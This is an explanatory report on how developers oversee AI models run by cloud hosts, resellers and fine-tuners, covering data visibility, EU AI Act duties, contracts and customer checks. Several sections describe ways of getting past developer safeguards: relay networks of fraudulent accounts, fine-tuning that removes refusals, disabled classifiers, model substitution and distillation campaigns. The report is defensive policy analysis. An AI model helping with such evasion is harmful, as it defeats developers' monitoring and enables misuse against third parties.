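# Oversight of AI models deployed on third-party infrastructure by resellers and fine-tuners

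## Who runs a model and what each party can see

An AI model can run on computers that do not belong to the company that trained it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models on their own machines, but developers also supply copies to cloud companies, let other businesses resell access, allow customers to train a model further, and sell to governments that keep their networks closed. Some publish their models for anyone to download. The developer usually still has a *usage policy*, its rules on what people may use the model for, and still has reason to worry that someone will use the model to attack a bank or design a pathogen. But it loses, to varying degrees, the ability to notice such misuse. Oversight of models on third-party infrastructure aims to make up for that loss through contracts, customer checks, monitoring, technical proof and inspection.

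The *developer* trained the original model. The *host*, often a cloud company, owns the computers the model runs on. A *deployer* uses the model in its own work or product. A *reseller* sells others access to a model it did not develop, with or without the developer's permission. A *fine-tuner* trains an existing model further on its own data. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) gives the example of Meditron, which is Meta's Llama model with extra training for medicine. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

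A fine-tuner changes the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, so much of what follows depends on who holds them.

### One request from end to end

Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's contract into a web application that summarises contracts. The application's maker bought access to Anthropic's Claude from a reseller. The reseller sends its traffic to Amazon Bedrock, the service that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses to run other companies' models.

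The application's maker is the deployer, and it knows the most. It has the lawyer's name, payment details and contract, and it can close the account. It adds its own instructions and sends everything on as a *prompt* through an API, a channel by which one program makes requests of another. However, it is not necessarily the best placed to act. Brown (2023) warned in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that the firms serving customers directly, some of them small, may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

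The text passes through the reseller's servers, and the reseller can refuse to forward a request. Resellers differ in what data they keep. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, stores metadata on each request (such as its length and response time) and samples a small number of prompts for anonymous categorisation.

OpenRouter mostly withholds the lawyer's identity from the model's provider. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hash, a scrambled code that stands for the person without naming them. If the application supplies no code for its individual users, they all share one identity from that point on, and a block that one of them triggers can apply to the whole account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar arrangement, in which an opaque code follows the request to whichever company serves it. Some unauthorised resellers,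 by contrast, run a *relay*, a server that pools accounts and forwards many customers' requests so that the developer cannot tell who the customers are.

The request then reaches the host, AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, so Anthropic can't see the contract, the summary or the logs. AWS can block the request, and it has the text during processing and, for Anthropic's newest models, for up to 30 days afterwards. AWS knows the reseller as a paying customer but doesn't need to know who the lawyer is. Any code sent with the request goes to AWS, not Anthropic.

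AWS also runs *safety classifiers*, automated systems that score requests and answers for signs of misuse. AWS says its classifiers assign a type of harm and a level of confidence, and it reserves the right to share the resulting metrics with the developers whose models it hosts. Those metrics may be all Anthropic learns about the lawyer's use of its model that afternoon.

The model itself is the last point at which a request can be refused. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and this training is stored in the weights, so it moves with them to whichever company runs the model. The answer then goes back through the same companies, any of which can withhold or change it before the lawyer reads it.

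If the application's maker had bought directly from a developer, the developer would have held most of these powers itself. On its own service, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or block a single end user. Blocking a single user works only if the customer sends a stable code for each user, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual code.

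Developers can learn more about customers further down the chain. With Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a platform can register the people and companies it serves and attach a profile to each request. Anthropic distinguishes individuals who use the platform's product from companies to which the platform resells Claude. But the platform supplies the details, such as country and account status, and Anthropic does not verify them.

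### From the developer's own service to a public download

A developer can see the most on its own service. OpenAI, for example, may keep abuse-monitoring logs there that contain prompts and responses. The main exception is *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the provider stores neither the prompt nor the answer after processing the request. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, OpenAI, 2026).

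What each party can see depends first on who operates the model and then on whose machines it runs on, so the cloud company named on the invoice is a poor guide. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways to buy Claude through AWS. In one, Anthropic operates the service and processes the text, while AWS handles log-in and billing. In the other, Bedrock, AWS does all of this. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic can also run Claude on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and store flagged conversations there for its own review, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems.

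When a cloud company operates the model, the developer usually cannot see the prompts or outputs. Microsoft, for example, does not give OpenAI the prompts and outputs from OpenAI's models on Azure. This privacy attracts many customers. The security firm Securosis argued in June 2026 that regulated businesses used AWS's Bedrock because model developers never saw their data there, and it accused AWS of breaking that promise by making it possible to share the data with them. AWS's *Data retention* now rules out such sharing.

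Fine-tuning on a hosted service further limits what the developer can see. The customer uploads examples and the host trains a private variant, which differs from the model the developer tested. On Azure, neither the examples nor the variant's traffic reaches OpenAI. The host can still monitor the variant. AWS, for example, may run its classifiers on fine-tuned models too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, likewise finds that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, while controls on the platform around it can survive.

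The customer becomes responsible for those outer controls once the weights are in its own data centre. Poolside, which sells AI models for programming, can run them on graphics processors in the customer's environment. The customer is then both host and deployer, and the developer learns what the customer chooses or has agreed to report.

On a closed government network, even a willing customer may have no lawful way to report to the developer. Even for unclassified data, Anthropic sends organisations that need the stricter US government security levels to Bedrock, where AWS controls all the infrastructure. A classified network has no ordinary connection to the outside, and its operator may be unable to tell the developer what the model is for.

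When people download a model's weights, the provider may have no customer relationship with them, and a cloud company may not be involved either. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Partnership on AI concedes that people can easily share open models and use them beyond the provider's control, which leaves legal action or community pressure to enforce the licence.

The table shows what each party can usually see in each case. Contracts can change this, and a developer that runs a fine-tuning service itself can see roughly what the first row lists for the developer.

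| Form of deployment | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Prompts and answers, unless ZDR applies; account details; any user codes the customer sends | The model, the classifiers and the rules, at any time | A request, a user or a whole organisation |
| Model operated by a cloud company | Usually no text; perhaps classifier metrics from the host | New versions it delivers; conditions it sets for access | Nothing directly; it can ask the host to act |
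| Fine-tuning on a cloud company's service | As above, and neither the training data nor the new variant | The base model it offers for future fine-tuning | Nothing directly; the host can block use |
| Weights in a customer's data centre | What the customer reports | Later versions, if the customer installs them | Updates and support |
| Closed government network | What the agency may release | Later versions, if the agency accepts them | Future supply |
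| Downloadable weights | Public traces, such as variants that people publish | Later releases only | Nothing, short of legal action |

### Who, what for, and which model

A developer looking down this table wants answers to three questions, and they call for different evidence.

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) treated the question of who is using a model as one of which companies build on it, and in which sectors and countries. They noted that hosts hold much of this information but hesitate to disclose it for reasons of competition and privacy. To address misuse, the developer needs to identify the person, or at least the account. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic explains that responsibility starts with knowing who is using the technology. A verified name is not enough, however, because someone else may be using the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise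 Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse that involved business customers' stolen credentials.

A single request rarely shows what a customer is using a model for. An engineer who has to repair a software flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may ask much the same question. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that the most serious misuse shows only when someone views many interactions together, because attackers probe repeatedly and spread the work over several sessions or accounts. This is a strong technical argument against deleting all records immediately, since a classifier that scores each request without retaining it cannot detect that forty harmless-looking fragments belong to a single job. But the argument does not require the developer to hold the records. OpenAI is testing a design in which automated systems examine the stored text and the company receives only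 a *safety signal*, a short alert giving the type or severity of the suspected misuse without the text itself.

Once someone else runs a model's weights, the developer cannot assume that the model is unchanged or that its safeguards are still on. A host might switch off a classifier to save money. A fine-tuner might unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. A reseller might practise *model substitution*, serving a different or altered model under the name of the one the customer asked for. Customers have as much interest as developers in knowing whether the model has been changed, since they may be paying for a model they never get.

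*Attestation* is a signed statement from a piece of hardware about exactly which software it has loaded. It is often combined with *confidential computing*, which processes data in protected hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. In principle, the two together let a developer check what a host is running without seeing any customer's text.

How well mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use work depends on whether the party being overseen cooperates. Ansari rated twenty such mechanisms and found commercial technology in production for fifteen. Those fifteen were rated ready only for a cooperative deployer and a user of low to medium skill, and none of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and rated the other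 two one step less ready, so the count of fifteen may be too high.

### Why customers hold back

The lawyer in the example has a duty to keep the contract confidential. *Legal privilege* protects communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court, and showing them to an outsider can put that protection at risk. Sharing trade secrets carries a similar risk, because the law protects them only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Patient records are covered by medical confidentiality and data-protection law, and they already pass through more organizations than a patient might expect. Brown sketches a diagnostic tool in which a hospital's X-rays go to one company's software, which contains a second company's voice-recognition model for the doctors' comments.

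Such customers often object to a particular party reading their data. Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers and heard that many work under rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and that they already have staff trained and cleared to read such material. Customers must also notify their own clients and change contracts for every additional company that holds the data.

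Anthropic's account of these complaints comes from an announcement of the product that addresses them, but customers' reluctance was strong enough to make the company change what it offered. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt models with compulsory storage because of privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That overstates the law, which regulates the storage of personal data but does not forbid it.

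Stein and Dunlop want more monitoring, but they grant that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. They also mention the case for monitoring usage only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs, the people who read a flagged conversation work for the customer, which may also employ the person who wrote it. Anthropic announced its design, in which the customer stores the records and receives the alerts, after Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) contrasted the two developers' approaches.

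## What law and contracts require of developers, hosts and fine-tuners

A developer that can't see how other companies use its model depends on the duties those companies have to it. Some of these duties come from law, mainly the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and most of the rest come from contracts.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties by role. The *provider* of a model develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company that builds the model into a product can become the provider of an *AI system*, which carries separate duties. The Act uses *deployer* only for whoever uses that system at work. When the lawyer summarises a contract, Anthropic is the model's provider, the application's maker is the system's provider and the law firm is the deployer, even though in ordinary language the application's maker has deployed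 Claude too.

The EU rules that matter most here cover *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets them. A developer can put a model on the market through an API, as a download, through a cloud service or as a copy on a customer's own machines. If it uploads the model to a repository that another company runs, the developer is still the provider. By the same reasoning, AWS doesn't become Claude's provider just by hosting it, although the Commission wants each case assessed separately. A developer can also exclude the EU by clearly forbidding distribution and use there. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company becomes the model's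 provider.

A provider must prepare two sets of documents. The first is technical documentation, which the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request. It describes how the developer built, trained and tested the model and how much computing power and energy that took. The provider must give the second set to companies that build on the model, even if they don't ask for it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this set covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider must keep both sets current. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set unless the model poses a *systemic risk*, meaning its capabilities are advanced enough to threaten public health or safety on a large scale.

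Developers send all this paperwork to their customers and learn nothing from it about what the customers do. Yet the developers of the most capable models remain responsible for much that happens later. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must keep assessing and reducing the risk for as long as the model is in use, protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, and report serious incidents. The Commission counts theft of the weights as a serious incident. If thieves copied Claude's weights from a host's servers, Anthropic would presumably have to report the theft even though it doesn't control those machines, and it might learn of the theft only because its contract required the host to notify it.

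The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not move the August 2026 enforcement date. Businesses also now have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark AI-generated content.

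The Omnibus delayed the rules for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties. Because of the delay, few of those duties apply yet.

So far the AI Office has mostly talked to companies rather than punished them. It told businesses that it would keep relying on technical discussions and use its formal powers when those fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor where one company or group supplies both the model and the system, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. Where another company builds the system, national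 authorities supervise that company and must go through the AI Office to get the model's technical documentation.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission considers this to happen only if the fine-tuner has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

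A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where *parameters* are the model's weights and *tokens* are the word fragments it learns from. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so this simple formula is usually accurate enough. The table applies it to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| | Operations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 trillion |
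| One-third threshold | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Substitute threshold, if the fine-tuner cannot estimate the original's compute | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| A typical small fine-tuning job | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 10 million |

The fine-tuning job would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach the threshold. If a fine-tuner retrains the whole model, the model's size cancels out, and reaching the threshold takes a third as many tokens as the original developer used. Hardly any customer has 5 trillion tokens of its own text.

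If the developer keeps its compute figure secret and the fine-tuner can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, where 10²³ is the level above which it generally treats a model as general-purpose. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵. In this example, the developer's secrecy lowers the threshold for its customers by a factor of 63, but the small job still uses only about 1/8,000 of the compute needed to reach it.

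A rule based on compute therefore covers companies that continue a model's training on an enormous scale but misses changes that need little compute, including fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals and many improvements in capability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, while most of the techniques studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some of those techniques, such as writing software that lets a model act as an autonomous agent, need no further training. Ansari compared existing thresholds and found none that based a duty on the compute used to run a model.

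The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that ordinary fine-tuners can work without a regulatory burden. It admits that few modifications currently meet the threshold and expects the number to grow. A fine-tuner that meets it generally has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties for the modified version.

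Strictly, compute is only an indicator. A fine-tuner who used little compute to strip the safeguards from a very capable model has arguably changed the model's systemic risk significantly, and the guidelines leave the Commission room to treat that fine-tuner as a provider. But the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third mark as the specific point at which a modifier becomes a provider, so a fine-tuner below that mark who had read the FAQ could reasonably assume they were exempt. The Commission's reading also doesn't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

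When a customer fine-tunes a model on a hosted service, the customer and the host each do part of the work, so it isn't obvious which of them is the modifier. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor, but otherwise leaves the question to be decided case by case.

It also hasn't said who must keep the documentation current when a modification is too small to create a new model. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads this as leaving that duty with the original provider, even though someone else changed the model. OpenAI would find that hard on Azure, where it can't see what customers have changed.

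There is little sign so far that people who publish modified models are filling the gap. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than 4.2 million descriptive pages on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, a month after enforcement began. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Of the 1,012 that described models, 955 claimed compliance or assigned responsibility for it, often in a sentence or two, and some passed responsibility to the user. One publisher mistook the Commission's 10²³ figure for a limit in the Act. These results suggest that someone who downloads a modified model will rarely learn from its page which duties come with it. They don't measure compliance, since a publisher can comply without naming the Act and many of the models are probably outside its scope.

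### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

Before the Commission published its guidelines, Williams and colleagues considered how governments could deal with anyone who modifies another organisation's model, by fine-tuning it or building software around it that gives it new abilities. They saw three broad options: regulate the modifiers, make the original developers responsible for limiting what modifiers can do, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and the courts.

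Regulating modifiers directly would let a regulator stop a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer to act. Well-meaning modifiers would also know what to do, and a simple registration duty would let governments identify who the modifiers are. But there are many modifiers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows customers to modify models, grew from just over 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, and some would ignore the rules if they thought nobody would check. A modifier with only API access may also be unable to find or fix a fault.

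Williams and colleagues would therefore start with the original developers, which are few and well funded and already take many of the precautions a law might require. A law could require a developer to test what modified versions of its model could do, monitor fine-tuning on its own service, vet customers before letting them modify the model, and leave a safety margin for changes it can't foresee. The developer could also have to run extra checks on any fine-tuning job that used more than, say, 10% of the original training compute.

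They acknowledge several risks. A regulator with power only over developers can't act against a modifier who defeats the developers' precautions. A developer barred from training on certain data might set up a subsidiary to do it instead. Developers that fear penalties may ban useful modifications, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they are monitoring use. The worry about storage looks stronger than it did in March 2025, given how banks and law firms have since reacted to compulsory retention. Few of these measures work once a developer has published the weights, so the modifications that are hardest to see remain largely unaddressed.

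Williams and colleagues also argue for patience because few cases of harm from a modified model have been confirmed. They suspect this is partly because harm is hard to trace to a modification. They propose to watch for such cases and add duties for modifiers only if guidance and rules for developers prove insufficient.

Those duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated. The modifier would then have to register and show that the new version was acceptably safe if it had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reasons to think it had created an unacceptable risk. Those reasons would include a warning from the original developer or heavy use of compute. The suggested starting point for heavy use is 10% of the threshold that brings a model under regulation. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that would mean 10²⁴ operations of further training,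 which is again far more than an ordinary customer would use.

In practice, then, the question about safeguards would decide most cases. This improves on the Commission's test because it focuses on the change that matters. Its weakness is the word "knowingly", because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and a company that never tests for this may never know. Unless the law also required a basic test, companies would have an incentive not to check.

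The remaining option is to rely on *tort* law, under which someone who carelessly injures another can be made to pay. Tort law can deal with risks that no lawmaker anticipated, and Williams and colleagues cite work suggesting that in the US it could fill part of the gap until regulation arrives and support regulation afterwards. But it applies only after the harm, and the victim has to show who was careless. A person whose bank account was emptied with the help of a modified model would struggle to find out what the developer, the host and the fine-tuner had each done. Those companies can also agree in advance which of them bears the cost by putting an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses, in their contracts.

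### How far a usage policy travels

A contract normally binds only the parties to it. If the lawyer breaks a promise to the application's maker, Anthropic usually can't sue the lawyer. Developers therefore ask each customer to hold its own customers to the usage policy. According to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 covers customers of cloud providers and people who use Claude through third-party products. How firmly the policy binds them depends on the contracts that link them to Anthropic.

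The strength of those contracts depends on small differences in wording. In commercial terms from April 2024, Anthropic required customers to "use reasonable efforts" to make their own users comply. A customer that published the policy had probably met this requirement, even if its users ignored the policy. OpenAI's *Business Terms* are stricter: customers "will not permit" end users to break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 goes further. It makes the customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account", including those of people who reach the model through the customer's application, so the customer's efforts to prevent violations matter much less.

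A developer can avoid depending on a reseller's drafting by making its own agreement with the final buyer. When a US government body orders Claude through a reseller, Anthropic has it accept terms under which "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms", which include the usage policy. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, also include its policy on the countries where it offers its services. For team and enterprise plans, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require the customer to tell its users that the usage policy applies. This notice helps if someone later claims not to have known the rules, but it doesn't ensure that users follow them.

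Under OpenAI's services agreement, a customer "may not resell or lease access to its Account or any End User Account". The agreement also provides for customers to offer applications to the public, so a company can charge for a product built on the model but can't sell its login. A relay breaches the resale clause. OpenAI can close the relay's accounts once it finds them, but the relay's own customers may never have agreed to anything with OpenAI, in which case OpenAI has no contract to enforce against them.

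For downloadable models, the licence takes the place of a contract, but developers who build applications on the models tend to drop its terms. Licences written for AI models, such as the one for Meta's Llama, can forbid uses like surveillance. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced such licences from models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only 4.2% of the steps from model to application kept a licence of that kind, and most of the rest ended in a permissive one that allows almost any use. Of 321 applications that used the programming model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's terms. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of model-to-application steps replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. That figure is not directly comparable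 with the 4.2%, which is the share of AI-specific licences that were kept.

The later study covers popular models whose makers disclose their training data, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face come with such a disclosure. It also tracks labels rather than legal rights. Dropping a label doesn't cancel the original terms, and some of these applications may comply with them anyway. But a business that builds on one of the 314 has no notice that StarCoder's makers prohibited any uses.

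### Promises and powers to inspect

Every clause quoted so far is a promise about how someone will behave. If a customer breaks one, the developer may have a legal claim, but the clause doesn't help the developer detect the breach.

Anthropic's terms of April 2024 came a little closer to allowing inspection. They required customers to "cooperate with reasonable requests for information from Anthropic" to support compliance with its policy. But the customer chose which records to send, and Anthropic had to take them largely on trust. A full *audit right* would let the developer, or an auditor acting for it, examine the records themselves or test the running system. To be useful, the clause would have to specify which records the auditor may see, who pays, how much notice the customer gets, and whether the developer needs evidence of a breach before requesting an audit.

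An audit right is also useful only if there are records to examine. Under zero data retention, prompts and answers may not be kept, so a contract that grants an audit right needs to require some logs too. Even without the text of prompts or answers, a log of which model version ran, which safeguards were on and who changed the settings would let a developer answer many of its questions without exposing a client's documents.

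AWS reserves the right to share classifier metrics with Anthropic, but this doesn't entitle Anthropic to receive them. A developer that wants to rely on data held by a host needs a contract clause requiring the host to send specific data at set intervals.

Incident-reporting clauses can be narrower than they first appear. OpenAI's services agreement requires customers to report promptly any unauthorised access to their accounts, such as through a stolen password. This doesn't obviously cover an authorised employee who uses the model to plan a crime, or an engineer who switches off a safety filter. A developer with reporting duties under the AI Act has good reason to ask for notice of these incidents too, and to set a deadline in hours or days, since the parties could disagree about what "promptly" means.

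The AI Office has stronger powers than any of these clauses gives a developer. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and have a model recalled from the market. But these powers apply to providers of general-purpose models. A bank that runs a lightly fine-tuned model in its own data centre doesn't count as such a provider under the one-third test, so the contract may be the only source of a right to inspect the bank's deployment.

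The right to suspend a customer gives a developer its most immediate power, at least on its own service, where threatening suspension may get answers that a request for information would not. Customers can also be suspended through no fault of their own. Anthropic's commercial terms dated June 2025, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, allow it to suspend a customer if a vendor cuts off a service that Anthropic needs to supply that customer, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

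## Verifying customers and detecting unauthorised resale

A developer can enforce a contract only against someone it can identify. Before selling access, a developer or host has to decide whom it will sell to and how much proof to ask for. Afterwards it has to notice when a customer starts selling that access to people who would have failed the checks.

### Who may buy access

Anthropic has some of the strictest rules, and *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how they expanded. At first a buyer needed a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. A Singapore firm majority-owned by a Chinese company therefore can't buy Claude, even though Singapore is supported. To apply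 this rule, Anthropic has to trace shareholders through holding companies, and ownership can change soon after it checks.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, prompted by certain uses of the model or signs of abuse. The check identifies who opened the account, but someone else may use it later. Anthropic has also looked for indirect signs of location. According to the identity-management company Okta, Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, then said it would withdraw it because it had developed other detection methods.

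Developers differ in which regions and Chinese-owned companies they will sell to. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* compares three of them. Anthropic restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong. OpenAI does too, but it sells to some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. Google allows sales in Hong Kong and Singapore under policies that forbid customers from using its models to train competing ones. As a result, OpenAI and Google have supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military. However, that list restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing, and US export law didn't stop the subsidiaries from buying AI services.

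Governments can demand stricter checks for the most capable models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its models. In a discussion published by ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire said the letter covered access from other countries or by foreign nationals inside the United States, though some details remain secret. Anthropic suspended its Fable and Mythos models and restored them on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions. A nationality rule is very hard to apply at short notice. A model developer can't determine citizenship from a phone number and a credit card, and if its customer makes an application that summarises contracts, the developer would need to know the citizenship of every lawyer who uses it. The US government has since gone back to letting each company decide which customers are too risky.

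### Whether a reseller must check its own customers

OpenAI's services agreement makes customers responsible for what their users do. This gives authorised resellers a reason to check their users, but the clause doesn't specify how. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, finds that routing services such as OpenRouter have weak incentives to check theirs. These services earn money by processing as many requests as possible, and they have no obligation to share their records linking requests to customers. OpenRouter offers a setting that limits requests to models whose makers permit distillation, but users choose whether to turn it on.

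The Atlantic Council wants checks on vendors and disclosure of ultimate owners to apply all the way down the chain of resellers and business customers. Resellers may not carry out such checks strictly, judging by a related business, renting out home internet connections through which customers can route their traffic. IPIDEA, a Chinese company in that business, told reporters that it checks names and ID numbers and uses facial recognition, but admitted that some of its resellers don't strictly carry out the checks it asks for, according to iTnews' *Global proxy operator IPIDEA denies Google's malicious intent allegations*. An AI developer should expect the same problem unless it can ask a reseller for the evidence behind a random sample of its customer checks.

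### How a relay works

A relay, which forwards its customers' requests through pooled accounts, skips all this. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such businesses, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, advertise openly and take payment in yuan.

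Few resellers do everything themselves. Qian describes a supply chain in which some businesses provide accounts, phone numbers or payment methods, others run the relay, and others buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals. If Anthropic shuts down one relay, its suppliers and customers remain, and another relay can soon work with them.

Relays are also cheap. Qian found that they usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, a discount of about 86% at roughly seven yuan to the dollar. The programmer Simon Willison attributes the discounts to abused free trials, stolen credit cards and payments that the relay later disputes with the card company, and he also mentions relays that send requests through other companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots (Willison, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that some relays save money by serving a different model from the one they advertise,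 and that some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data.

Qian lists university professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the buyers in this market, whereas most descriptions from Washington concern rival AI companies. CNAS found that the leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. China's Ministry of State Security has warned developers that relays could steal their accounts and spy on their devices, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). The ministry advised them to use authorised platforms, which rules out Claude in mainland China.

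Some customers want answers in bulk for *distillation*, the training of one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. Developers legitimately distil their own models, for example to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission gets a model that the original developer can't monitor or switch off. Relays can also hide people who want help with an attack. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, mentions personalised phishing messages and malicious commands for hacking.

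### What Anthropic and Team Cymru measured

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, a number that one busy programmer could reach.

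Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, technical details attached to requests, and in some cases observations by other firms. These details led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It identified MiniMax partly by comparing the timing of requests with the company's published product plans. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

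Anthropic also described a single relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks spread requests across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic doesn't say whether most of the 24,000 accounts belonged to this network, which also carried requests from unrelated customers.

These figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected. They aren't broken down by platform, so it's unclear how much of the activity happened on services such as Bedrock, where Anthropic can't normally read the text. Anthropic didn't publish the logs, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. It also has a commercial interest, since the accused companies compete with it.

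The count is also a poor measure of how much the exchanges helped. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that 16 million exchanges would amount to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens thought to make up one of the training datasets for DeepSeek's R1 model, although CNAS says it would exceed them by "orders of magnitude". DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, so at the same average length it would have collected fewer than 4 billion tokens, less than that dataset. CNAS concedes that measuring the benefit precisely would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that nobody outside the companies has the materials to do so.

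The problem continued after the February disclosure. A few months later, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, more than the other three companies combined.

*80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the number later rose to more than 80,000. The relays in the first count were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single host could remove most of the market by cutting off its own customers.

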